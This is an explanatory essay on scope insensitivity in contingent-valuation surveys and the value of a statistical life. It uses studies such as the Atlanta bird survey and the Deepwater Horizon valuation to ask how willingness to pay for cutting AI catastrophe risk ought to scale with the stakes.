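# Scope Insensitivity and the Value of Reducing AI Catastrophe Risk

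## What would it mean to value AI risk in proportion to the stakes?

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people place on a benefit to rise much less than in proportion to its size, or not to rise at all. Economists and psychologists know it mainly from surveys about the environment and public safety. In the most famous one, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds and about $88 to save 200,000. The same tendency could matter far more for an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI systems or their misuse that kills a very large number of people, up to human extinction.

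Many specialists think such an event is possible. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are judgements because, as Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, nothing has yet killed 5 billion people, so there is no historical frequency from which to estimate the risk. If the risk is real and a policy would lower it a little, we can ask how much that reduction is worth and whether people would pay more for one ten times as large. The tools economists use to value road safety and cleaner air can give us a rough idea of the right amount, which we need before we can call anyone's answer too small.

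### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get a stated benefit. Economists can learn a good deal about WTP for a smoke alarm from sales figures. WTP for a public good is harder to estimate, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A lower risk of human extinction is about as pure a public good as there could be. A safety rule that makes disaster less likely also protects the people who voted against it, and nobody can buy a private portion of that protection, so it has no market price.

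Contingent valuation is one way round this. The OECD describes it as asking people directly for their willingness to pay (WTP) for a hypothetical change in a good that no market sells. Early surveys asked respondents to name an amount. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual format today is a mock referendum, in which each respondent sees one randomly chosen cost and votes for or against the policy at that cost. A single vote shows only whether that person's WTP is above or below the amount, so researchers estimate the average from how support falls as the cost rises. In a textbook example from the same paper, the share of yes votes drops from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50, and six statistical methods all give a WTP of between $18 and $21. In 120 data sets from real surveys, support failed to fall as the cost rose in 22% of comparisons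 between cost amounts.

The alternative to surveys is to look at what people do, such as how much extra they pay for airbags or how much extra pay they take for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley write that US agencies rely mainly on such wage comparisons, and European agencies mostly on surveys. No job's wage isolates the risk of AI catastrophe, so researchers have to use surveys or extrapolate from how people value avoiding other kinds of death.

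Cost-benefit analysis adds up everybody's WTP for a policy and compares the total with the policy's costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that if total benefits exceed total costs, the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose, leaving everyone better off. The test ignores whether they actually do, and who gains and who loses. The EPA treats it as one input among several, but an executive order requires US federal agencies to run a formal analysis for any rule they expect to affect the economy by $100 million or more.

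When the benefit is fewer deaths, the analysis uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to put a money value on safety. The VSL is WTP for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In the EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that means one fewer expected death. Together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million.

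The name misleads people, and the EPA has proposed replacing it. The VSL is a price per unit of risk, so a VSL of $10 million means that removing a one-in-a-million chance of dying is worth $10. Nobody in the example has offered $10 million, and the figure doesn't show what a person or government would pay to save someone from certain death. The EPA intends it for risk reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, spread over many people. Agencies estimate how many statistical lives a rule will save and multiply by the VSL, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The figure rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* sets it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, so $10 million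 is a round number on the low side.

### Three ways the stakes can grow

"Bigger stakes" can mean at least three things for an AI catastrophe, and people might respond to one of them while ignoring the others.

A policy that cuts the risk of AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% saves as many lives in expectation as one that cuts it from 1% to 0.9%, because both lower the risk by 0.1 percentage point. The first may seem less effective because it removes only a fiftieth of the risk, while the second removes a tenth.

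The number of people who would die can change too. An AI-assisted attack might kill ten thousand people or several billion. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They assume fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine.

The stakes also depend on whether humanity survives. A disaster that kills everyone kills only 1% more of the population than one that kills 99%, but it also rules out recovery and any later generations. How much that adds to the loss is a question of ethics as much as economics. Jones's model includes a separate term for the welfare of future generations, which he sets to zero in his main calculation.

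An older calculation gives some idea of how much that term matters. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the planet, multiplies a $5 million value of life by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get $30 quadrillion. It then tries counting future lives, at $129,000 per person per year for as long as the Earth lasts. At that rate, one year of 6 billion lives is worth $774 trillion, so the total passes $30 quadrillion after 39 years, a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left. Shulman and Thornley think this is why governments should not base policy on the value of future generations. They argue that many people reject the premise, and that those who accept it would have to impose extreme costs on people now alive for tiny cuts in risk. Their own case for spending more counts only the deaths a catastrophe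 would cause, not the loss of future generations.

Some people dispute even the idea that a risk's weight should be proportional to its probability. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, writing about accelerator disasters, valued a life at only $50,000 because the probability was so tiny. *The Black Hole Case* returns to $5 million, on the ground that the worth of a life does not depend on how likely it is to end. The two valuations differ by a factor of 100 even if both sides agree on the physics.

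### Some response and a proportional response

A scope test compares willingness to pay for different amounts of the same good, either within one person's answers or between groups who see different amounts. Much confusion comes from mixing up two ways of reading the result.

Scope sensitivity can refer to whether people will pay more for a larger benefit or to how much more they will pay. Economists measure how much more with scope elasticity, the percentage rise in willingness to pay (WTP) for a one percent rise in the size of the benefit. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* that an elasticity of zero means no response and one means a proportional response. At 0.4, a 10% larger benefit raises WTP by 4%. Elasticity can also exceed one, when people care disproportionately about the larger amount.

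Small differences in elasticity have large effects on WTP when the stakes grow. Suppose the elasticity stays constant and one policy cuts risk by ten times as much as another. With an elasticity of one, people would pay ten times as much for it. At 0.5 they would pay about 3.2 times as much, and at 0.2 only about 1.6 times. If the benefit grows a thousandfold, as it easily could between preventing a local accident and preventing a national disaster, an elasticity of 0.2 means that WTP rises only about fourfold.

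(The formula matters for jumps this big. Dugstad and colleagues measure percentage changes from the midpoint between the two amounts. If WTP doubles from $100 to $200 while the benefit grows tenfold, their formula gives an elasticity of 0.41. The constant-elasticity version gives 0.30. Anyone comparing studies has to check which one the researchers used.)

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, object that the standard scope test only establishes whether a difference in WTP is statistically significant, and a large enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. Among the studies they reviewed that had run scope tests, only three let them judge whether the response was big enough. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, rejects their preferred remedy of checking whether the values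 of the parts add up to the value of the whole, and proposes measuring scope elasticity instead.

That still leaves open how large an elasticity has to be. In 1993 an expert panel that included the economist Kenneth Arrow assessed contingent valuation for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and wanted to see an "adequate" response to scope. Arrow and other members later wrote that "plausible" would have been a better word, and that plausibility is a judgement call. One group of researchers has since treated any elasticity below 0.2 as too low. Dugstad and colleagues regard that threshold as ad hoc, with no clear basis in theory or data.

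They also warn that many studies fit a model in which each extra unit of the good adds the same amount to its value. Such a model yields an elasticity of exactly one whatever the respondents thought, so a proportional valuation in a published table may reflect an untested assumption.

### A benchmark

We can now estimate a proportional valuation of AI risk in dollars. The estimate uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and a population of 340 million Americans, slightly fewer than the 341.8 million that the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) reports. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all of them by 0.1 percentage point, or 1 in 1,000.

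- Expected deaths averted: 0.001 × 340 million = 340,000.
- Value: 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.
- Value per person: $3.4 trillion ÷ 340 million = $10,000.

The 340,000 expected lives saved are an average over possible futures, not a count of identifiable people. In 999 of a thousand futures, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell, the policy makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. In the remaining one, it saves everybody. The average is 340,000 lives, or roughly eight years of US road deaths.

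On this arithmetic, a cut of 0.01 percentage point is worth a tenth as much, and so is a cut of 0.1 point in the risk of an event that would kill one in ten Americans.

| Cut in probability | Share of Americans who would die | Expected deaths averted | Total value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | all | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion | $10,000 |
| 0.01 point | all | 34,000 | $340 billion | $1,000 |
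| 0.1 point | one in ten | 34,000 | $340 billion | $1,000 |
| 0.01 point | one in ten | 3,400 | $34 billion | $100 |

The two middle rows are equal because the calculation only multiplies probability by deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it causes would rank the second row above the third.

Published estimates use the same method with different inputs. Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million and gets $100,000 a person; a tenth of that risk gives the $10,000 above. Shulman and Thornley also use a 0.1-point reduction in risk, but theirs covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI combined, and their inputs are cautious throughout. With 330 million Americans, a five-in-nine chance of dying in a catastrophe and a VSL of $7 million, they get 181,500 expected lives saved, worth at least $1.27 trillion. Discounting for a benefit that arrives only after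 ten years lowers this to $646 billion. Using the Department of Transportation's current VSL raises the $3.4 trillion benchmark to about $4.8 trillion. All these figures exclude the roughly 95% of the world's population outside the United States.

The benchmark is only a point of comparison, and reasonable choices could change it by a factor of five or more. The linear calculation assumes an elasticity of one for both probability and deaths, and gives no weight to the survival of humanity. Evidence from surveys, experiments and actual choices is needed to tell whether anyone's willingness to pay follows this pattern.

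### Two questions that get confused

A low elasticity is an empirical finding that people's valuations respond weakly to scope, and it is not enough to establish whether they are making a mistake.

It makes sense for people's valuations to rise somewhat less than in proportion to the stakes, because budgets are limited and people tend to value an extra unit of something less the more they have. Dugstad and colleagues cite a proof that, under the textbook assumptions about consumer preferences, scope elasticity lies between zero and one and can be arbitrarily close to zero. A proportional response is therefore a special case, even for a fully rational consumer. It also becomes unaffordable when risks are large. Jones's figure of $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk exceeds the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year, one of several signs that the VSL works less well at this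 scale.

This defence is weaker for very small risk reductions. By the benchmark, a cut of 0.001 percentage points is worth $100 a person and a cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000. If someone who could afford $1,000 offers $100 for either, their budget doesn't explain the answer. Diminishing returns don't explain it either, because both cuts are small. They may have missed the difference between two small decimals, or they may have been answering a question other than the one asked.

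Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, favour something close to the last explanation. They argue that the dollar amounts people give in these surveys are better understood as expressions of how bad they feel something is than as economic preferences. If they are right, someone who names the same sum for saving a thousand lives as for saving a million may not think the two are equally valuable, and the sum may only reflect how upset they were.

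## Do survey valuations of public goods rise with the amount provided?

The idea that the dollar amounts people state in surveys mostly measure feeling grew out of a debate over surveys about birds, lakes and oil spills. The debate began in the mid-1980s and still isn't settled. None of the surveys mentions AI, but they are the largest body of evidence on whether people state a higher WTP for more of a public good, and a lower risk of AI catastrophe would be a public good.

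### The bird study

Around 1990, migrating waterfowl were dying in open ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta what they would pay for a regulation requiring owners to cover the ponds. Each person filled in one of three questionnaires, which differed only in whether the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year.

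Mean WTP came out at $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in every group.

Average WTP rises by a tenth, from $80 to $88, as the number of birds rises a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000. The scope elasticity is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.02, so doubling the number of birds adds between 1% and 2% to average WTP. Someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds and valued every bird equally would have offered $8,000 for 200,000.

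William Desvousges, who led the work, had expected the survey to pass such a simple check and thought a companion experiment would get the attention. In that experiment, 1,607 people valued a programme to limit the damage from either small oil spills only or all spills. Those who named their own amount offered more for the programme covering only small spills than for the one covering all spills.

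Defenders of contingent valuation have criticised both experiments, with some reason. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that the oil-spill questionnaire gave a lower chance of success against large spills, so the bigger programme was also less reliable. The bird questionnaires described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which would all look small to anyone who went by the percentages. A handful of very large answers also distorted the means. In Carson's trimmed data, WTP rose with the share of birds saved, and the relationship was statistically significant. But the fitted amounts rise only from about $47 to about $64, an elasticity of roughly 0.07, and he concedes that the study should probably count as evidence for insensitivity.

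The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their answers out loud. The mean valuations, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122, and they reported no significant effect of scope. Carson removed the six largest answers and got means of $38, $45 and $61, which rise with the number of birds. This changes the result of the scope test but barely changes the size of the response, since people offered about 60% more money for a hundred times as many birds (an elasticity of 0.10).

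### Parts, wholes and moral satisfaction

Daniel Kahneman had raised the problem earlier, at a government workshop in 1984, with a graph on which Toronto residents appeared willing to pay only a little more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. This became a standard example in arguments against contingent valuation, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kahneman never published a statistical test of it, and when Carson read the amounts off the graph, he found that WTP was about 50% higher for the whole province than for Muskoka.

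The fuller case came from Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*. They telephoned three groups of 66 to 78 people. One group valued a broad package of environmental services, then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. Another group started at disaster preparedness, and the last valued rescue equipment alone. The mean answers were:

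| Good | Group starting with environmental services | Group starting with disaster preparedness | Group starting with rescue equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People therefore valued the same rescue equipment at $14 or $123 depending on what they had heard about beforehand. The three groups' first answers, $136, $152 and $123, hardly differed, although the goods ranged from a whole field of public spending to a small part of it.

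Kahneman and Knetsch used the term "embedding" for this pattern, in which people's WTP for a good depends on whether they value it alone or as part of a larger bundle, so part and whole can end up with similar values. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, pointed out that their data contain two different embedding effects, and using one name for both has caused a lot of later confusion. Economists accept the spread along the bottom row, because a person who has just paid for a broad package has less money left and less need of any one item in it. Only the similar opening answers look like scope insensitivity.

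Their explanation was that respondents were buying "the moral satisfaction of contributing to public goods". The economist James Andreoni called this feeling warm glow, the pleasure of giving apart from anything the gift achieves. If people are paying only for warm glow, a small good cause will satisfy them as much as a large one.

The groups were small and the descriptions short. Critics also doubted that the people who heard about "environmental services" had any reason to think the term included disaster preparedness. If they had none, their $136 and the next group's $152 were valuations of unrelated things, and the similar amounts are not evidence of scope insensitivity.

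### How an oil spill brought scope into the law

This research might have stayed in academic journals if the tanker Exxon Valdez had not run aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. US law lets public trustees claim damages for injured natural resources, and a lot of money depended on whether those damages included nonuse value, which is what people would pay to keep a place intact even if they will never go there. Interior Department rules from 1986 had allowed trustees to count nonuse value only when they could not measure any use value. In 1989, in *Ohio v. Interior*, a federal appeals court cleared the way for trustees to claim nonuse value whenever they could measure it reliably, but it did not define "reliably".

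Contingent valuation was the main way to measure nonuse value, so a great deal of money suddenly depended on its reliability. Exxon hired economists, including the bird-study team, and invited them to propose research. Kevin Boyle, who worked with Desvousges and colleagues, maintains that the company did not influence the choice of topics or methods. He also says the team kept its questions simple because a judge or jury might have to follow them. The government's lawyers had originally retained Boyle, but he swapped places with an economist whom Exxon's lawyers had hired.

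The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel, chaired by Arrow and Robert Solow, to help it write rules for damage claims after oil spills. The bird study was one of the few studies cited in the panel's 1993 report. The panel would treat a survey as unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (quoted in Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*). In practice, this meant a scope test on separate groups of people. The panel also preferred a mock referendum to asking people to name a sum.

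In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman criticised survey valuations over the embedding effect, in which, for example, a person would pay about as much to clean up one lake as to clean up five including that one. They wrote that either the surveys were defective or the survey method does not measure preferences accurately. They favoured the second explanation and thought that respondents often had no preferences about the good. They also said that they knew of no quantitative tests apart from those by Kahneman and by the Exxon-funded researchers, and that proponents of the method had never run comparable ones.

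### The defenders' count

Carson replied by listing more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and the group offered the larger amount was willing to pay significantly more. In 19 of them, much of the value came from people who would never use the good. The list includes studies of Australian forests, Norwegian acid rain, North Carolina sea turtles and marine litter on distant beaches.

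He also reanalyzed the critics' data. Diamond and colleagues had compared WTP to protect Rocky Mountain wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference. Their statistical test did not use the order of the sizes. When Carson and Nicholas Flores entered acreage as a number in the model, they found a significant effect. In the same survey, people would pay $29 on average to protect one large area and $79 to protect all 57, which cover about ten times as much land, so the elasticity is about 0.44.

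Other defenders disputed the claim that respondents ignore what researchers tell them. Michael Hanemann designed a survey on Mono Lake in California that asked each person to value three successive rises in the water level. People offered a good deal for the first rise, more for the next, and much less for the last, which would have toppled many of the lake's mineral towers, so their offers didn't simply increase with the amount of water. Carson adds that across 616 comparisons, survey values for things like recreation correlated at 0.83 or better with values that researchers inferred from behaviour, which would be odd if survey answers never moved with the amount. But Carson's evidence covers goods that people use, and the dispute is mostly about goods they don't use.

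Carson's list shows that scope insensitivity is not inevitable in surveys. It is weaker evidence that insensitivity is rare, because a study needed only one significant difference (at the 10% level) to be listed, and many of the studies made several comparisons. Carson attributes the remaining failures to small samples, poor design, quick telephone or mall interviews, and respondents' doubts that the good would be delivered. These are real faults, and the bird study had some of them. But if researchers treat every failed test as a sign of a bad survey, no failed test can count against the method.

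### How often surveys pass, and by how much

Later reviewers tried to count failed scope tests as well as successful ones. Smith and Osborne (1996), in *Do contingent valuation estimates pass a "scope" test?*, pooled estimates of what people would pay for clearer air at national parks. They argued for judging contingent valuation on many studies, because a single scope test depends heavily on its assumptions. Carson reports that, in an earlier version of this work, the values rose systematically with the improvement in visibility.

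The broadest tally gives the defenders less support. Burrows and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed the kind of studies in dispute. Chung (2025) reports in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* that 27 of the 59 failed a between-group scope test, so a little over half passed. Seven of the 11 studies on forests failed.

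Some of those failures may be statistical noise. One vote per person gives little information, so the results depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Whitehead and colleagues reran 52 comparisons in which separate groups should have differed in a predictable direction. Nine tested scope, and the rest tested things such as health risks and real versus hypothetical payment. Between 26% and 73% of the comparisons showed a significant difference at the 10% level, depending on which of several ordinary formulas was used to convert votes into WTP. With a common one, the truncated mean from a logit model, four of the nine scope comparisons passed. Whitehead and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether contingent valuation is valid. They also mention a survey that failed the scope test when it used a single vote per person but passed when it used a series of votes on different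 versions, because the series gave more precise estimates.

Passing a scope test requires only a detectable difference in valuations, but a policy that is a hundred times better should raise them by more than that. The table gives the size of the response as an elasticity for the surveys where it is available. The elasticities are calculated from the mean amounts, assuming constant elasticity, except for the Amazon survey by Chung.

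| Survey | Increase in the good | Increase in WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all answers | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, trimmed data | 100 times | 1.4 times | 0.07 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, six largest answers removed | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.10 |
| Wilderness areas | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.5 times | about 1.7 times | 0.58 |

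Valuations rise least with the amount provided where the range of amounts is widest. Five rows are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since three of them use the same questionnaire and the goods and methods differ. But the elasticity of 0.5 comes from much smaller differences in amount, which matters to anyone who wants to apply it to two AI policies when one is a thousand times more effective than the other.

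Choice experiments, in which people pick between packages that differ in several features and in cost, give similar figures. Dugstad and colleagues estimated elasticities of 0.13 to 0.58 for the expansion of renewable energy in Norway, depending on the feature, the region and the statistical model, and they consider this range adequate and plausible. They also cite simulations by Whitehead in which the elasticity falls between 0.18 and 0.97 in 95% of cases if the value of extra units gradually declines. Most of the Norwegian range falls within these bounds, while the bird study is far outside them.

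The newest results are more favourable to survey valuation. Chung's preregistered experiment showed people the Amazon for nine minutes, through a virtual-reality headset or on an iPad. The headset group sat in a room at 32°C with 70% humidity and a scent of rain on wet soil. Everybody then saw a satellite view that zoomed to show programmes protecting 20% and 50% of the forest. The elasticities were 0.588 with the headset and 0.576 with the iPad, so the heat and scent made little difference. Because every participant valued both programmes, this test was easier to pass than the one in Atlanta. The experiment also had no group that took an ordinary written survey, so we can't tell whether the pictures helped. A 2026 choice experiment on biodiversity varied the size of the improvements offered. With two of the three ways of describing the area, respondents reacted to the absolute size of an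 improvement rather than its position in the range they saw, and they passed scope tests both within and between groups.

### Deepwater Horizon

The most careful survey so far was designed to give US agencies a figure for the harm to nature from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers, who included Carson, Hanemann and, this time, Boyle, spent more than three years on the questionnaire. Nearly 150 interviewers then completed 3,656 interviews in homes around the country between October 2013 and July 2014. They told each household that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government ran a prevention programme, and that the programme would be completely effective. They then asked whether the household would vote for it if that meant paying a one-time tax, set between $15 and $435.

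Half the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other half heard about the same injuries plus harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. At each of the five tax amounts, support for preventing the longer list of injuries was 2 to 6 percentage points higher. Mean willingness to pay was at least $136 per household for the shorter list and at least $153 for the longer one. Multiplying the larger figure by about 113 million households gives the headline value of $17.2 billion.

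The survey passed the scope test narrowly. The $17 difference between the two means is a little under two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. It is also hard to judge whether a 12% increase is a weak response, because there is no common unit for comparing dolphins, corals and snails with marshes and birds. The method may also hide some of the difference. It treats everyone who would pay $435 as willing to pay exactly that, and those people account for about four fifths of both averages. If the longer list raised the amount they would pay from $500 to $600, the estimate would not change.

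BP settled with the government in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources. The details behind the settlement are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

### Must the parts add up to the whole?

Critics wanted a test of scope sensitivity that did not depend on anyone's judgment of how much valuations should plausibly rise. For example, a fourth group of shoppers in Atlanta could have been told that the government was already saving 2,000 birds and asked what they would pay to save another 198,000. If the original answers were true valuations, this group should have offered about $8, the difference between the $80 offered for 2,000 birds and the $88 offered for 200,000. If it had offered about $80 instead, the two parts would have added up to $160, which is inconsistent with the $88 offered for all 200,000 birds.

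The adding-up test requires that willingness to pay (WTP) for a part, plus WTP for the remainder among people who already have that part, equal WTP for the whole. It has the advantage of allowing people to value each extra bird less than the last. Answers would pass even if that value fell steeply, but not if people were indifferent to the number of birds. Strictly, the people who value the remainder should also have paid for the first part, which makes the questionnaire harder to write and answer.

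Desvousges, Mathews and Train argued for the adding-up test in 2012. Their main example was a study of water pollution by David Chapman and others, which had found a significant effect of scope that the three judged too small. Chapman and colleagues replied that the criticism was invalid because it misinterpreted the survey. The three then ran the test and reported in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015) that contingent valuation failed it. John Whitehead questioned their grasp of the theory and objected to the burden they had put on respondents. They replied in 2020 with a list of 12 mistakes they said he had made. Whitehead (2024) admits one, says that correcting it does not change his conclusions, and defends the other 11 as mostly standard practice.

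Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept that the adding-up test follows from standard theory, but they say it needs stronger assumptions about preferences than a scope test does and isn't ready for use. Diamond had applied an earlier, simpler version to the bird study. Hanemann and others pointed out that this version makes an easily overlooked assumption, that saving birds from oil is equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population. Many people would think the two different, since only saving birds from oil prevents a harm that people cause.

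Bishop and Boyle object to requiring every survey to pass the test, and they seem right. The test is still the best idea either side has had for finding out why valuations in a survey don't rise with the amount provided.

### Which explanations fit

Several explanations would let respondents off the charge of ignoring scope. They don't all survive the numbers.

Economists' default explanation is falling marginal value, which works well enough for the Amazon, since protecting the first fifth of a forest could easily matter more per hectare than protecting the next 30%. In the bird study, though, the answers imply a value of 4 cents per bird for the first 2,000 birds and 0.004 cents per bird for the next 198,000. That is a thousandfold drop before the covers had saved more than about 2% of the population. Textbook theory permits such preferences, but it is hard to believe that shoppers in Atlanta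 had them.

Substitutes and limited budgets explain why people paid less for rescue equipment when it came late in a list. They can't explain similar answers to the opening question, where no group had yet spent anything. A median offer of $25 also doesn't look like the limit of anyone's budget. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on these effects. The effects were generally inconsistent with budget limits, with warm glow, and with the idea that people treat the question as a request for a contribution. Baron and Greene preferred to explain them by prominence, the tendency to judge an option by its most important feature and neglect the others. On this account, people would focus on the type of good, such as birds in oil, and neglect the number.

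Andreoni's theory of warm glow was about voluntary gifts, but the usual survey since the NOAA panel has people vote on a tax, which gives nobody the satisfaction of having donated. Kahneman and Knetsch also allowed that some causes give more moral satisfaction than others, which makes it hard to name a result that would count against them. The economist Glenn Harrison thought motive was irrelevant. "I call my utility 'jolly'", he wrote, and what Kahneman and Knetsch called theirs was their own business. He is right that a cost-benefit analysis should count what a person would really pay, whatever the reason. But if people would pay for the satisfaction of having helped at all, the amount doesn't show how much help to buy.

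The more general version of the psychological account, that people translate an attitude into dollars, has some direct support. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a 1993 study of 16 environmental and health issues, mean WTP closely tracked other measures of attitude, including a simple rating of each threat's importance. Kahneman's account implies this result, but an economist would also expect it, because people ought to pay more for what they think is more important. The two accounts make different predictions only when the quantity changes and the subject stays the same, which is why scope tests are so important.

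The defenders have good evidence that vague wording can hide an effect of scope. In two of the studies Carson describes, on toxins in sport fish and on air pollution, an early version of the survey showed no effect of scope and a clearer version did. Vague wording probably accounts for many of the outright failures. But it can't fully explain the size of the response, because the Deepwater Horizon team still found only a modest one after three years of design work.

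Disbelief is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a Kentucky survey, people would pay less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them. The researcher, Richard Ready, suspected that nobody believed the full programme would be delivered, and experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and others suggest that people generally see very large programmes as less likely to deliver. Discounting large promises in this way is sensible. But for disbelief alone to make people pay the same amount across a hundredfold range, the perceived chance of success would have to fall about a hundredfold too, and covering many ponds isn't that much less credible than covering a few. Disbelief is a stronger explanation for AI policy, because voters are familiar with ponds, nets and tax bills but have never seen a programme that prevents an AI catastrophe. They might doubt a promise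 to remove most of the risk far more than a promise to remove a little of it.

### One respondent, one question

One objection is that none of this is a mistake. Each person in Atlanta saw one number of birds and gave one answer, so no one contradicted themselves. There is also no correct price for saving 20,000 birds, so an offer of $78 can't be wrong. The inconsistency of valuing 200,000 birds about the same as 2,000 appears only when a researcher compares the averages of different groups.

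Boyle makes a related complaint about his own experiment. Shoppers in a real market can compare a small bottle with a large one. Separate-group tests remove that comparison but still require the consistency it would have produced, which he calls a level of rigour that we don't demand of ordinary purchases. Carson reports that when the same person values several amounts, the larger amount almost always gets a higher value. Critics answer that a person who sees two amounts side by side knows that the bigger one is supposed to cost more, and can put a higher number on it without any view of how much higher it should be.

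People may well respond to scale only when they can compare amounts, in which case the Atlanta shoppers weren't irrational. But random assignment means that the three groups were alike on average, so if the group asked about 2,000 birds had received one of the other questionnaires, its average offer would almost certainly have been about the same. Even if the shoppers were rational, an agency that used the survey to decide how many ponds to cover would have learned nothing about how much the number of birds mattered to people.

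It also matters whether people compare options when they make real decisions. Consumers compare bottles on a shelf, but voters and legislators mostly consider policies one at a time. Someone deciding whether to support an AI safety law, without comparing it to one that would cut the risk ten times as much, is more like a shopper given one questionnaire than a participant in Chung's experiment looking at two maps of the Amazon.

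## Do people pay more for larger cuts in their risk of death?

The disputes over birds and oil spills never settled how much more a larger benefit should be worth. For small cuts in a person's own risk of dying, standard economic theory implies that a cut twice as large should be worth almost twice as much. Surveys about mortality risk are therefore a stricter test of scope sensitivity than surveys about birds. They are also more relevant to AI policy, because the main benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would be a lower chance of dying.

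### Why the answers should be nearly proportional

The economist James Hammitt set out the reasoning in a 2000 essay, which appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*. Suppose a person has income w and a probability p of dying this year. Money has a value of u(w) to them if they live and a lower value of v(w) if they die, since they may still want to leave some to their family. Their expected wellbeing is

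U = (1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w).

The most they would pay for a cut in risk is the amount that leaves U where it started. For a very small cut, this means that

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)].

The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die. The denominator is the average value of one more dollar, where u′ is the value of that dollar to someone who lives and v′ is its value to someone who dies. Neither changes much when p drops from 28 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000, so the person should pay nearly the same amount for each equal cut in risk.

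The amount people will pay for each additional cut of the same size falls a little, for two reasons. Someone who has paid for the first cut has less money left for the next. They are also slightly more likely to survive to spend their money, so they are less willing to part with it. Economists call the second the dead-anyway effect, because a person who will probably die soon has little reason to save.

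Hammitt considers someone who earns $40,000 a year, has a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next year (about the average for Americans aged 25 to 54) and has a VSL of $5 million. This person would pay between $493.74 and $500 to lower that chance to 27 in 10,000, and between $974.80 and $1,000 to lower it to 26 in 10,000. The larger cut is therefore worth at least 1.95 times as much as the smaller one, which is a scope elasticity of at least 0.96, compared with 0.02 in the bird study.

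The calculation assumes that VSL rises by no more than 1% when income rises by 1%. Newer estimates of this increase in the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (2025) range from 0.5% to 1.5%, and most are at or just above 1%. Even at 1.5%, the person would pay at least 1.92 times as much for the larger cut.

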